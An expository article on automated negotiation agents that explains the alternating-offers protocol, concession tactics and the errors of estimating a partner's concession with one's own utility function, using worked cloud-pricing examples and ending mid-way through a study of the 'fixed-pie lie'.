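# Inferring a negotiating partner's concessions and deadline from its offers when its utility function is unknown

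## How automated agents bargain and what they hide from each other

Automated negotiation is the branch of computer science in which software agents bargain on behalf of people or organisations. Much of the early work was aimed at business processes. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings designed their model in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* around British Telecom's procedure for quoting a customer the cost of a network, in which agents for the company's departments and for outside credit checkers had to agree on prices, dates and quality. Since 2010 researchers have entered their agents in a yearly tournament, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). De Jonge's *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (2025) is a textbook for complete beginners.

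Human negotiators may exchange only ten or so offers, but they also talk between offers and reveal a good deal by doing so. Software agents can exchange thousands of offers in less than a minute and usually exchange nothing else. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) surveys the techniques agents use to learn about the other side from those offers. "Opponent" is the field's usual term for the other side, but "partner" fits just as well, since both agents normally prefer some deal to none.

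### Taking turns

Suppose a customer wants to rent computing capacity from a cloud provider, and each has an agent to do the bargaining. The agents negotiate a price between 100 and 200 dollars a day and a delivery time between 0 and 10 days. The provider's agent opens with 190 dollars a day and delivery in eight days. The customer's agent can accept, make a counteroffer, or walk away. If it makes a counteroffer, the opening offer lapses and the provider's agent has the same three choices. Most work on two-party negotiation uses this procedure, called the alternating-offers protocol, and so does ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026).

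The protocol doesn't specify when an agent should accept an offer. Under a common rule, which Faratin and colleagues build into their model, an agent accepts an incoming offer if it is better than the one the agent is about to send. So an agent may reject an offer in round 5 and accept the same terms in round 15 only because its own demands have fallen.

The protocol also doesn't require agents to concede. A stricter variant, the monotonic concession protocol, requires each new offer to be worth less to its sender than the one before, and it requires the agents to disclose at the start how they rank the options on each issue. Under the ordinary rules, the customer can't assume that the provider's next offer will be a concession, because it might be worth as much to the provider as the last one, or more.

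### What an offer is worth, and to whom

Each agent judges offers with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible agreement a number, usually between 0 and 1. The most common kind scores each issue separately and adds up the scores, weighted by importance. For an agreement x on n issues this linear additive utility is

u(x) = w₁·v₁(x₁) + w₂·v₂(x₂) + … + wₙ·vₙ(xₙ)

where vᵢ scores the value agreed on issue i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The form is quick to compute, but it cannot express dependencies between issues. A customer who cares about fast delivery only if the price stays within its budget needs a non-linear function.

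Let the provider put a weight of 0.8 on price and 0.2 on delivery, because it earns by the day and has some use for extra time. The customer is in a hurry: 0.3 on price and 0.7 on delivery. Both score each issue in a straight line from worst (0) to best (1), in opposite directions. Four offers that the provider might make then have these values:

| Provider's offer | Utility to the provider | Utility to the customer |
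|---|---|---|
| 190 dollars, 8 days | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| 190 dollars, 4 days | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 180 dollars, 8 days | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 200 dollars, 6 days | 0.92 | 0.28 |

The two sides want opposite things on both issues, yet both do better with 200 dollars and six days than with the opening offer of 190 dollars and eight days. The opening offer is therefore not Pareto optimal, meaning that some other agreement would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The provider cannot tell this because it cannot compute the right-hand column.

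The customer has the same problem in reverse. A concession is the utility an agent gives up, by its own utility function, when it moves from one offer to the next. If the provider follows its opening offer with 190 dollars and four days, it concedes 0.88 − 0.80 = 0.08. If it instead offers 180 dollars and eight days, it also concedes 0.08. The first move raises the customer's utility by 0.28 and the second by 0.03. The customer can calculate these gains from the offers, but not the provider's concession, which depends on weights and scoring functions that the provider keeps private.

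If the two sides bargained only over price, the customer would see each of the provider's moves in dollars, though not how much a dollar matters to the provider. With several issues, dollars no longer measure the whole concession, since part of what the provider gives up may be days. The utility scale is also arbitrary. Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020) point out in *The current state of automated negotiation theory* that an agent that multiplied all its utilities by ten would make the same decisions. A concession of 0.08 therefore means something only relative to a fixed range, which is why the 0-to-1 convention matters.

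Agents have good reason to keep their utility functions private. The organisers of the 2026 league give the example of two people dividing a fruit basket. Anna likes bananas least but pretends to like them best. She then "gives up" the bananas to Bart, who wants them, and takes the apples and cherries she wanted. Bart believes he has received a large concession, but Anna gave up only the fruit she likes least. The league rewards such deception directly. Besides its gain from the deal, each agent gets a share of one extra point. The more accurate its estimate of the partner's utility function is relative to the partner's estimate of its own, the larger its share. ANAC measures an estimate by how closely its ranking of the possible deals matches the partner's true ranking.

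### When no deal is better, and when time runs out

An agent's reservation value is the lowest utility at which it still prefers agreement to no deal. If the provider could lease the same machines to someone else on terms worth 0.4 to it, its reservation value is 0.4, and it should refuse anything lower. In a negotiation about price alone, the reservation value corresponds to a reservation price, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will take. Reservation values are also normally private, so two agents can start bargaining without knowing whether any agreement would satisfy both.

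An agent's other limit is its deadline, written T, the time or round after which it leaves without a deal. Both agents may share a known deadline. The 2026 league fixes a known number of rounds, so its entrants don't need to infer when their partner must stop. Deadlines can also be private. Faratin and colleagues give each agent its own, using the example of a video link that must be in place when a conference starts, after which there is no point in discussing its price. If the provider must stop after round 20 and the customer after round 25, the negotiation ends at round 20 for both, and only the provider knows that in advance.

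A discount factor makes an agreement lose value gradually, by the formula u(x)·δᵗ, where δ lies between 0 and 1 and t is the fraction of the available time that has passed. With δ = 0.5, a deal worth 0.80 at the start is worth about 0.57 at half-time and 0.40 at the end. A deadline leaves the deal's value unchanged through the last round, then removes the deal. An agent with steep discounting may hurry even though nothing will force it to leave, while an agent with a close deadline may lose nothing by waiting until just before it. Baarslag and colleagues report a game-theoretic result in which fully rational agents with deadlines simply wait, and the deadlines can completely override the effect of discounting.

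### Conceding by the clock

How should an agent get from its opening demand down to its reservation value? One very common answer is a time-dependent tactic, a rule that lowers the agent's demands as a function of elapsed time only. In its polynomial form the agent aims at time t for an offer of utility

u(t) = 1 − (1 − r)·(t/T)^(1/e)

where r is its reservation value and T its deadline. At t = 0 the agent demands 1, the best it could get, and at t = T it demands only r. In between, the concession exponent e bends the curve. With the provider's reservation value of 0.4 and its deadline of 20 rounds, the targets come out as follows:

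| Round | e = 0.2 | e = 1 | e = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.850 | 0.545 |
| 10 | 0.981 | 0.700 | 0.478 |
| 15 | 0.858 | 0.550 | 0.434 |
| 18 | 0.646 | 0.460 | 0.413 |
| 20 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

With e = 0.2, a strategy known as Boulware, the provider concedes about 3% of its range by the halfway point and 41% in the last two rounds. With e = 5, known as Conceder, it concedes 87% by the halfway point and the remaining 13% after that. Neither pattern depends on what the customer does.

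The formula sets how much the provider demands, but not which offer it sends. In the standard specification, the agent picks at random among the offers closest to its target. With a target of 0.80, it could offer 190 dollars and four days or 180 dollars and eight days, which are very different offers to the customer. Faratin and colleagues originally applied the curve to each issue separately, so the price would move from the agent's best value to its worst acceptable one on its own schedule. They also defined an exponential version of the curve. When the exponent is small, an agent using this version holds out longer before it starts to concede than one using the polynomial.

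Anyone comparing concession exponents across papers or programs has to check the formula each one uses. Faratin and colleagues call the exponent β and Baarslag and colleagues call it e, but both raise elapsed time to its reciprocal, so values below 1 mean late concession. NegMAS, the Python platform on which the 2026 league runs, uses more than one convention. Its *TimeDependentAgent* follows the same orientation as the papers, with 0 for an agent that never concedes. Its BoulwareAgent also concedes late, but with an exponent described as above 1. The exponential curve in the NegMAS source code applies the exponent to the time remaining instead of the time elapsed, with presets of 0.125 for Boulware and 4 for a Conceder. The preset named "linear" on that curve is 0.725, where the polynomial formula would have 1.

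### Conceding in response

The other common family, behaviour-dependent tactics, sets an agent's concession by what the partner has just done. The main example is tit-for-tat, in which an agent concedes more when its partner has conceded more. Faratin and colleagues proposed such tactics to protect agents under no great pressure to agree from exploitation. Their versions copy changes in the issues themselves, such as a drop in price, which both sides can see. An agent can also mix the two families. If a time-dependent tactic gives a price of 186 dollars and an imitative one gives 178, a provider that weights the first three times as heavily will ask for 184, and the customer will see only that final price.

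### Why the partner's concession and deadline matter

An agent that wants to reciprocate a concession needs to know how large it was. If the customer mistakes the provider's move from eight days to four for a large sacrifice and makes a large one in return, it has overcompensated for a move that lowered the provider's utility by only 0.08. If it mistakes the cut from 190 dollars to 180, which lowered the provider's utility by the same amount, for a token gesture and hardly moves, a provider that also plays tit-for-tat will then concede more slowly. Baarslag and colleagues therefore list accurate reciprocation among the reasons for modelling a partner.

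An agent that knows its partner's deadline knows how long it can hold out. Agents tend to concede most just before they have to leave, so an agent with more time than its partner can gain by stalling. Suppose the customer insists on immediate delivery from the provider with e = 0.2. In round 15 the provider would not agree at any price in the range, because even 200 dollars would give it a utility of only 0.80 and it is still holding out for 0.858. In round 18 it would agree for about 181 dollars a day, and in round 20 for 150. A customer that can stay until round 25, and knows that the provider cannot, saves 31 dollars a day by waiting out the last two rounds. If the customer's own time runs out in round 18, knowing the provider's deadline does not help, and 181 dollars is the best it can do. Guessing too late a deadline is the serious mistake, because a customer that stalls until round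 22 in the belief that the provider will still be there loses the deal and has to fall back on its own reservation value.

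## Measuring the partner's concession with one's own utility function

The customer in the cloud example cannot calculate what the provider gives up from one offer to the next, but it can calculate what it gains itself. The own-utility proxy takes that gain as an estimate of the provider's concession. If xₖ is the partner's latest offer and xₖ₋₁ the one before it, then

estimated concession = U_own(xₖ) − U_own(xₖ₋₁)

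true concession = U_partner(xₖ₋₁) − U_partner(xₖ)

The two offers change places because a concession lowers the partner's utility and normally raises the agent's.

The main argument for the proxy is that it needs no information the agent lacks. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013) point out in *A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations* that a partner can be "nice" by giving up some of its own utility or by offering the agent more, and that the agent can reciprocate in either way. Of the four resulting combinations, only the one in which the agent accepts less for itself after being offered more needs no model of the partner's preferences. Pittl, Mach and Schikuta (2025) report in *A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies* that AQUAMan, a cloud system by Najjar and colleagues, estimates concessions with the same formula and uses the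 estimate to lower the agent's acceptance threshold, the least utility at which it will take an offer.

### One round, step by step

Suppose the customer last asked for 120 dollars a day and immediate delivery, which would give it a utility of 0.94. The provider's previous offer was 190 dollars a day and delivery in eight days, which would give the customer a utility of 0.17. The provider now offers 185 dollars a day and delivery in six days.

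The customer scores the new offer at 0.3·0.15 + 0.7·0.40 = 0.325. Subtracting the previous offer's score gives an estimated concession of 0.325 − 0.17 = 0.155. To reciprocate in full, the customer lowers its own target by the same amount, from 0.94 to 0.785. The provider's offer is still far below that, so the customer rejects it and sends a package worth 0.785, such as 125 dollars and two days. The move to 185 dollars and six days lowered the provider's own utility by only 0.08, so the customer's estimate is almost twice the true concession.

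The customer's package of 125 dollars and two days is worth only 0.24 to the provider. An offer of about 172 dollars and immediate delivery is worth the same to the customer but 0.58 to the provider. To find the better package, the customer needs some idea of what the provider wants. Nice Tit for Tat, the agent that Baarslag and colleagues entered in the 2011 ANAC tournament, therefore learns a model of its partner's preferences, but still reciprocates in terms of its own utility.

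The proxy also can't be computed until the partner has made two offers, so the agent needs another rule for its opening offers. The tit-for-tat negotiator in NegMAS has a setting for the size of its initial concession. Another setting, "kindness", makes it concede faster or slower than strict reciprocity would, and a third makes it demand more when the partner does not seem to concede.

### What tit-for-tat copies

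The original tit-for-tat tactics of Faratin and colleagues work on one issue at a time and copy the partner's changes in its value, not in utility. Let bₖ be the partner's latest value for the issue and a the agent's own last value. The table shows each tactic applied to a seller who last asked for 200 dollars and a buyer who has offered 100, 110, 120 and then 130 dollars. The figures come from Lee and Chang (2008), *Evaluations of Tactics for Automated Negotiations*.

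| Tactic | Agent's next value | Seller's next price |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | a · bₖ₋₁/bₖ | 200 · 120/130 ≈ 185 |
| Random absolute | a + (bₖ₋₁ − bₖ) ± a random whole number | 200 − 10 = 190, before the random part |
| Averaged, over γ moves | a · bₖ₋ᵧ/bₖ | with γ = 3, 200 · 100/130 ≈ 154 |

All three tactics cap the result at the limits of the agent's acceptable range. The relative and absolute tactics can also copy an earlier move instead of the latest one. The absolute tactic includes a random part to get the agents out of local minima, where pure imitation would keep them stuck.

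The fraction in the relative tactic is a ratio of offers, not a ratio of concessions as *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it, so the seller can concede more dollars than the buyer did. When the buyer raises its offer by 10 dollars to 130, the raise is about 7.7% of the new offer. The seller takes the same percentage off its price of 200 dollars and gives up about 15. Lee and Chang follow a seller who asks for 300 dollars, then 290, and then uses the relative tactic against a buyer who starts at 100 and adds 10 each round. By round 9 the seller is down to 171 dollars and the buyer accepts. The seller has come down by 129 dollars and the buyer has come up by 70. Lee and Chang prove that a seller who uses this tactic always reaches the midpoint between the two opening prices before the buyer does.

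The averaged tactic does worse for the seller. Despite its name, it applies the change over the whole window in every round, so it counts each of the buyer's moves γ times. With γ = 3 and the same buyer, the seller ends up at 130 dollars in round 7. Only under the absolute tactic does the seller concede one dollar for each dollar the buyer concedes.

### From single issues to whole packages

An agent that copies each issue separately needs no estimate of utility, but it cannot answer a concession on delivery with one on price. Lee and Chang therefore apply the tactics to whole packages, using the agent's own utility for each package. Without its random part, the absolute tactic becomes

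next target = U_own(own last offer) − [U_own(xₖ) − U_own(xₖ₋₁)]

The term in brackets is the own-utility proxy, the same calculation the customer made above. The agent can now trade issues off against each other, but it no longer directly observes the concession it is copying. Williams, Robu and colleagues object to tit-for-tat for this reason in *Using Gaussian Processes to Optimise Concession in Complex Negotiations against Unknown Opponents*. The tactic assumes that the agent can observe the partner's concession, and an agent that has to measure it in its own utility may concede more than it needs to.

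Copying ratios is still a bad idea at this level. Had the customer used the relative tactic in the round above, its target would have fallen from 0.94 to 0.94 · 0.17/0.325 = 0.49, giving up 0.45 in return for a gain of 0.155. This imbalance comes from the tactic rather than the proxy. Lee and Chang prove that the relative tactic puts its user at a disadvantage even when the two sides' utilities add up to 1 for every package, so that the agent's gain exactly equals the partner's loss.

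The absolute version has its own weakness, because it can make the customer settle for too little. If the customer mirrors every change, its target in any round is 0.94 minus the total improvement in the provider's offers since the first, which was worth 0.17 to the customer. Target and offer therefore meet halfway between 0.94 and 0.17, at 0.555, whatever path the provider takes. Yet 200 dollars with immediate delivery would give the customer 0.70 and the provider 0.80. Baarslag and colleagues call plain mirroring "far too nice" because it settles for about half when much better deals for both sides often exist. Their agent instead estimates the Nash point, the agreement that maximizes the product of the two utilities, and measures progress towards that. If the partner has come 70% of the way to the Nash point, the agent makes an offer 30% short of it from the other side.

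### When the estimate is right on a single issue

Faratin and colleagues assume that the two sides have opposed interests on every issue, so a change on any issue that raises one side's score lowers the other's. When there is only one issue, the proxy therefore has the right sign, because if the customer's utility has gone up, the provider's must have gone down.

The assumption can fail. They cite a negotiation in which a police officers' union and the city hall discovered that they both wanted the police commissioner fired. A union using the proxy would have counted the city's agreement to the firing as a concession, though the city gave up nothing. They propose settling such issues at once and removing them from the negotiation.

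How accurately the customer can measure the size of the provider's concession with its own utility function depends on the shapes of both agents' functions. Suppose they bargain over price alone and the customer's utility falls linearly from 1 at 100 dollars to 0 at 200, so each cut of 10 dollars is worth 0.10 to it. If the provider's utility rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the same range, each cut lowers the provider's utility by 0.10 and the estimate is exact. If the provider's utility instead rises linearly from 0 at 150 dollars to 1 at 200, each cut within that range lowers it by 0.20, and the estimate is half the true concession. When both functions are linear, the estimate is off by a constant factor, the ratio of their slopes. The customer can still tell whether one move was twice as large as another, or whether the provider is conceding faster, but it doesn't know how much to concede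 in return.

Even that is lost if the provider's utility function is curved, so that each extra dollar matters less to the provider the more it already gets. An example is the utility ln(p/100)/ln 2 at price p, which also runs from 0 at 100 dollars to 1 at 200.

| Provider's price cut | Customer's estimate | True concession | Estimate ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 to 190 dollars | 0.100 | 0.074 | 1.35 |
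| 150 to 140 dollars | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| 110 to 100 dollars | 0.100 | 0.138 | 0.73 |

The customer overrates the early cuts and underrates the late ones. If the provider gives up exactly 0.10 of its own utility in each of ten rounds, its price cuts shrink from 13.4 dollars in the first round to 7.2 in the last, and the customer's estimates of its concessions shrink from 0.134 to 0.072. The provider appears to be slowing down, although it concedes at a constant rate. An agent that inferred a deadline from these estimates would be fitting the wrong curve.

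### When several issues move at once

With several issues, the estimate can be wrong even if every scoring function is a straight line. Suppose that both sides score each issue over the same range, in opposite directions. Let dᵢ be the distance that the partner's new offer moves issue i towards the agent, as a fraction of that range. The cut from 190 dollars to 185 is a movement of 0.05, and the change from eight days to six is one of 0.20. Let wᵢ be the agent's weights and, from here on, let vᵢ be the partner's weights instead of scoring functions. Then

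estimated concession = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

true concession = v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + vₙdₙ

Both are weighted averages of the same movements. How far apart they can be depends on how differently the two sides weight the issues. Let m be the smallest of the ratios wᵢ/vᵢ and M the largest, with all the partner's weights above zero. If no issue moves away from the agent and at least one moves towards it, the ratio of estimated to true concession lies between m and M. The proof takes two lines:

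1. By definition m·vᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ M·vᵢ for every issue, and since dᵢ ≥ 0, it follows that m·vᵢdᵢ ≤ wᵢdᵢ ≤ M·vᵢdᵢ.
2. Adding up over all issues gives m · (true concession) ≤ estimated concession ≤ M · (true concession).

The first line requires every dᵢ to be nonnegative, so the bound fails for mixed moves, in which the partner concedes on one issue and demands more on another.

If the agent's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the partner's are 0.2 and 0.8, the ratios are 4 and 0.25. A true concession of 0.08 can then look like anything from 0.02 to 0.32. The estimate reaches either extreme when only one issue moves. In the cloud example, the customer's weights of 0.3 and 0.7 against the provider's 0.8 and 0.2 give a range from 0.375 to 3.5. Three possible moves from the opening offer of 190 dollars and eight days cover it from end to end:

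| Provider's next offer | Customer's estimate | True concession | Estimate ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 dollars, 8 days | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.375 |
| 185 dollars, 6 days | 0.155 | 0.08 | 1.94 |
| 190 dollars, 4 days | 0.28 | 0.08 | 3.5 |

Williams and colleagues note the same effect in their setting, where a small change in the partner's utility can look like a large one to the agent.

If both sides have the same weights, m and M are both 1 and the estimate is exact. Bargaining is then zero-sum, meaning whatever one side gains, the other loses. The documentation of the NegMAS negotiator states that its method "implicitly assumes a zero-sum situation". If the weights differ, at least one ratio is above 1 and at least one is below 1, because each set of weights adds up to 1, so the agent will overrate some moves and underrate others.

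Different weights do less harm when the partner always moves the issues in the same proportion. If a provider takes 5 dollars off the price for every two days it takes off delivery, the error factor is 1.94 in every round, so the customer can still compare one round with the next. A partner keeps the proportion fixed when it moves each issue through its range on the same time-dependent curve. If it instead picks at random among packages near a target utility, the proportion varies and the error factor changes from round to round.

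The agent cannot calculate m and M, since it doesn't know the partner's weights. But it knows the movements, and the true concession is a weighted average of them, so the concession must lie between the smallest and the largest. After the move to 185 dollars and six days, the customer can conclude that the provider gave up between 0.05 and 0.20. After a move on delivery alone, from eight days to four, it can conclude only that the concession was between 0 and 0.40.

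## When the estimate misleads and what the error costs

When the partner concedes on one issue but demands more on another, the limits on the proxy's error no longer hold. The estimate can then be positive when the partner has conceded nothing overall, or zero when it has conceded a great deal.

Suppose the two sides' priorities now differ more sharply than before. The customer cares mainly about price and gives it a weight of 0.8, against 0.2 for delivery. The provider cares mainly about having time to set up the machines, so its weights are 0.2 for price and 0.8 for delivery. Movements are again fractions of each issue's range, positive if they favour the customer.

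### A free swap and a hidden concession

The provider previously offered a price of 190 dollars with delivery in eight days, and now offers 150 dollars with delivery in nine days. The price has moved 0.4 towards the customer, and the delivery time has moved 0.1 away from the customer.

estimated concession = 0.8·0.4 − 0.2·0.1 = 0.30

true concession = 0.2·0.4 − 0.8·0.1 = 0

In the next round the provider offers 162.50 dollars and four days. The price has moved 0.125 away from the customer, and delivery has moved 0.5 towards the customer.

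estimated concession = −0.8·0.125 + 0.2·0.5 = 0

true concession = −0.2·0.125 + 0.8·0.5 = 0.375

Suppose the customer now plays tit-for-tat, subtracting each estimate from its own target. The customer knows nothing about the provider's priorities, so it keeps asking for immediate delivery and changes only the price.

| Provider's offer | True concession | Customer's estimate | Customer's reply | Reply's utility to the customer |
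|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 dollars, 8 days | – | – | 110 dollars, immediate | 0.92 |
| 150 dollars, 9 days | 0 | 0.30 | 147.50 dollars, immediate | 0.62 |
| 162.50 dollars, 4 days | 0.375 | 0 | 147.50 dollars, immediate | 0.62 |

The customer raises its offer by 37.50 dollars a day in return for a move that did not lower the provider's utility. The provider then cuts the utility it demands by almost half, and the customer repeats its last offer. If the provider now waits for a concession before making another, the negotiation stalls. The customer is demanding a utility of 0.62 and the provider 0.445, although a deal at 100 dollars and ten days would give each of them 0.80.

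The estimates also reverse the timing of the concessions. The provider held firm and then yielded, but the customer recorded a large concession followed by none. Anyone inferring a deadline from that record would wrongly conclude that the provider conceded early.

The size of the misreading follows from the weights. A swap on two issues is free to the partner if v₂d₂ = −v₁d₁. Substituting this into w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ gives

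estimated concession = v₁d₁ · (w₁/v₁ − w₂/v₂)

which in the example is 0.08·(4 − 0.25) = 0.30. If the two sides have the same weights, the term in brackets is zero and a free swap looks free. With the weights used here, the largest free swap runs from 200 dollars and seven and a half days to 100 dollars and ten days. The customer would read it as a concession of 0.75.

### Does the swap deserve an answer?

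Williams and colleagues warn that an agent may concede too much, and the swap shows how this can happen. The hidden concession shows that the proxy can also make an agent concede too little. If the provider moved equally far on both issues on average, the customer's overestimates and underestimates would cancel out, because each side's weights add up to 1.

A sensible partner, however, looks for changes that please the customer while giving up little itself, and the proxy overrates those changes. The better the partner is at finding them, the more a tit-for-tat agent's concessions will exceed the partner's.

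The swap raised the customer's utility by 0.30, but this gain does not measure the provider's willingness to yield. The provider demanded 0.82 both before and after the swap, so the customer has learned nothing about how much less the provider would accept. The proxy is still an exact measure of what the customer gained, and the customer has every reason to welcome the swap and encourage more like it.

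The customer could also reward the swap without giving up any utility. Its last offer was 110 dollars and immediate delivery. If it changes that to 100 dollars and delivery in four days, its own utility stays at 0.92, while the offer's value to the provider rises from 0.02 to 0.32. Each side will then have improved its offer to the other by 0.30 with no loss to itself. But to find that package, the customer again needs a model of the provider's preferences.

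### Six kinds of move

In *Let’s dans! An analytic framework of negotiation dynamics and strategies* (2011), Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov sort every possible move into exactly one of six classes by how it changes each side's utility. In the table, the partner is the side that moves. Each example starts from a provider's offer of 160 dollars and six days and uses the weights above.

| Class | Partner's utility | Agent's utility | Example of a new offer | Provider's change | Customer's change |
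|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | falls | rises or stays the same | 130 dollars, 3 days | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Nice | stays the same | rises | 120 dollars, 7 days | 0 | +0.30 |
| Fortunate | rises | rises | 115 dollars, 9 days | +0.15 | +0.30 |
| Selfish | rises | falls or stays the same | 170 dollars, 7 days | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Unfortunate | falls or stays the same | falls | 180 dollars, 3 days | −0.20 | −0.10 |
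| Silent | stays the same | stays the same | 160 dollars, 6 days | 0 | 0 |

The proxy is only the last column. It is 0.30 for the concession, the nice move and the fortunate move, though the provider loses 0.30 in one of these cases and gains 0.15 in another. It also doesn't distinguish a selfish move from an unfortunate one. A value of zero may mean that the partner repeated its offer, made a concession like the one the customer missed above, or made a selfish move. For example, if the provider went from 160 dollars and six days to 150 dollars and ten days, it would gain 0.30 but the proxy would be zero.

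Unfortunate moves are the most damaging to misread. The provider that offers 180 dollars and three days has given up 0.20 of its own utility to try to please the customer. A customer that mirrors every change sees its own utility fall by 0.10, treats this as a retreat, and raises its demand by the same amount. Since negotiators sometimes demand more to show displeasure at the last move, the provider may well take this as a rebuke.

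Hindriks and his co-authors ran a tournament and classified every move, which shows how often such moves occur. One entrant, ABMP, concedes on every issue regardless of what the other side wants. When it played against itself over the sale of a used car, 21% of one side's moves and 14% of the other's were unfortunate. An agent using the proxy would have counted all of those as retreats. In two other negotiations, where the sides wanted opposite things on every issue, ABMP made no unfortunate moves against itself, because a partner that gives way on every issue at once can't make the receiver worse off.

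Nice moves are often deliberate. An agent can avoid conceding too early by first trying packages that are worth the same to itself but might suit the other side better. In one pairing in the tournament, 48% of the moves made by a strategy that learns its partner's preferences were nice, 10% were fortunate and 35% were concessions. At least 62% of the moves that the proxy would have counted as concessions therefore did not reduce the strategy's own utility. The proportion depends heavily on the negotiation, and when the same strategy negotiated a service contract with the same partner, more than 80% of its moves were concessions.

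### When both sides want the same thing

The city's agreement to fire the police commissioner would be a fortunate move in the six-class scheme, because both sides wanted it, but the proxy would count it as a concession.

A shared preference can also produce the opposite error. Suppose the cloud contract must say which of two data centres will host the machines, and both sides prefer the northern one. A provider that assumes opposed interests may switch its offer from the northern site to the southern one as a concession. That makes both sides worse off, and the customer sees the change as a less generous offer. Hindriks and colleagues explain that a strategy like ABMP makes unfortunate moves when the two sides agree on an issue, because it concedes on that issue as it does on the others.

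People also have trouble with issues on which both sides want the same outcome. *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2017) describes a simulation by the psychologist Leigh Thompson in which pairs negotiated eight issues, including two on which their preferences were identical. In 39% of the pairs, the negotiators failed to agree on the outcome they both wanted for at least one of those two. Those who did agree often wrongly believed they had beaten the other side, mistaking a shared preference for a concession.

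### Partners that choose packages at random

A partner that picks at random among packages near its target utility produces misleading estimates without intending to. The agent that Williams and colleagues built draws a random offer within 0.025 of its target and widens the range only if it finds nothing there. They chose this method because its speed lets the agent try more packages in the time available. All these packages lie close to one indifference curve, the set of packages that the agent values equally.

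Suppose the provider holds its target at 0.80. The packages it values at 0.80 range from 200 dollars and seven and a half days to 100 dollars and ten days, and their value to the customer ranges from 0.05 to 0.80. If the provider picks offers uniformly at random along this line, the customer's utility will differ by 0.25 on average between two successive offers. The customer will see what look like large concessions and large retreats, even though the provider's demands haven't changed.

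The customer can barely detect real concessions among these random swings. If the provider lowers its target by 0.01 each round, its offers improve for the customer by only 0.0025 a round on average, while the random swings are a hundred times as large. The improvement is small because most of what the provider gives up is delivery time, which the customer hardly values.

How much this harms the customer depends on how it responds to losses. If it mirrors losses as well as gains, its target moves up and down with the noise but doesn't drift, because only the total change since the first offer counts. If it answers gains and ignores losses, perhaps because it doesn't want to withdraw an offer it has made, it gives up an average of 0.125 per round. After three rounds, its demand has fallen by an average of 0.375 even though the provider has conceded nothing.

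Random Walker, a strategy in the tournament, is an extreme case. It picks its offers at random from all those worth at least 0.6 to itself. Its moves were split about evenly among concessions, fortunate moves, selfish moves and unfortunate moves. A move that raised the other side's utility was therefore about as likely to raise Random Walker's own utility as to lower it, so the sign of the proxy gave practically no information about whether Random Walker had conceded.

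Random Walker also misled Trade-Off, a strategy that doesn't play tit-for-tat. Trade-Off tries to make offers its partner will like by choosing packages similar to the partner's own offers. In a ten-issue negotiation, about 10% of Trade-Off's moves were unfortunate when it played against itself, compared with 36% or 37% against Random Walker, depending on which side Trade-Off represented.

### Selling the same utility twice

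A partner that knows it faces a tit-for-tat agent can deliberately change its offers without giving up any utility. Suppose the customer opens with a demand worth 0.95 and mirrors every change in the provider's offers. The provider will accept nothing below 0.80. It opens with 200 dollars and seven and a half days, the package on its 0.80 indifference curve that is worst for the customer, then cuts the price by 20 dollars and adds half a day to the delivery time in each round.

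| Provider's offer | Utility to the provider | Utility to the customer | Customer's estimate | Customer's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 dollars, 7.5 days | 0.80 | 0.05 | – | 0.95 |
| 180 dollars, 8 days | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 160 dollars, 8.5 days | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 140 dollars, 9 days | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

After three moves the provider's offer meets the customer's target, and the customer accepts. The provider has conceded nothing, but the customer estimates that each side has conceded 0.45, so the deal looks fair to it. The provider could have continued to 100 dollars and ten days without losing anything, which would have given the customer a utility of 0.80 instead of 0.50.

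Suppose a more straightforward provider opens with 100 dollars and ten days and stays there. This offer gives the provider a utility of 0.80, the same as the other provider asked for, and gives the customer 0.80 from the start. But the customer never sees an improvement, so it keeps its target at 0.95 and rejects the offer, even though it accepts 0.50 from the provider that began with a bad offer and improved it without giving up any of its own utility. An agent that rewards improvement in its own utility gives its partners a reason to start with bad offers.

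The provider can do this without knowing the customer's utility function. It only needs to know that price, relative to delivery, matters more to the customer than to itself. If it guesses wrong, its first swap will make the customer worse off, and it can try the opposite swap. Neither swap lowers the provider's own utility. Hindriks and colleagues called for a measure of how exploitable a negotiation strategy is, arguing that a good strategy must withstand partners that try to exploit it as well as incompetent ones. A strategy's average result against partners that aren't looking for this weakness would not reveal it.

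### The same assumption in people

People also tend to make the proxy's zero-sum assumption, which psychologists call the fixed-pie bias. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most negotiators start out expecting completely opposed interests. Bottom and Paese (1997), in *False Consensus, Stereotypic Cues, and the Perception of Integrative Potential in Negotiation*, argue that people expect this because they use their own preferences as a cue to the other side's. An agent that uses the proxy does much the same when it substitutes its own weights for its partner's.

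People can correct the assumption during a negotiation, though. In Thompson and Hastie's two studies, negotiators learned that both sides could gain, mostly within the first few minutes, and those who learned this early earned more than those who learned it late. The proxy has no such correction, so the customer applies the same weights to the provider's hundredth offer as to its second, whatever the offers in between suggest about the provider's priorities.

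The bias also makes people easier to deceive. In *The Misrepresentation Game* (2016), Gratch, Nazari and Johnson studied a lie in which a negotiator claims to have the same priorities as the other side, as Anna did when she pretended to like bananas best. They call it the fixed-pie lie because it confirms what the victim already believes. In their model, each side ranks five issues from 1 to 5 in importance and accepts deals that seem fair and efficient. If every issue can be divided without limit and the liar knows the victim's ranking, lying beats honesty for every pair of rankings except those where the two sides' interests really are directly opposed. The victim always gets 7.5 of a possible 15 points.

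They then tested the lie on 75 people recruited online. Each participant read a dialogue about dividing a basket of fruit, then accepted or rejected the partner's proposal. The proposal was the same in all three versions of the dialogue, but what the partner said about its own preferences differed.

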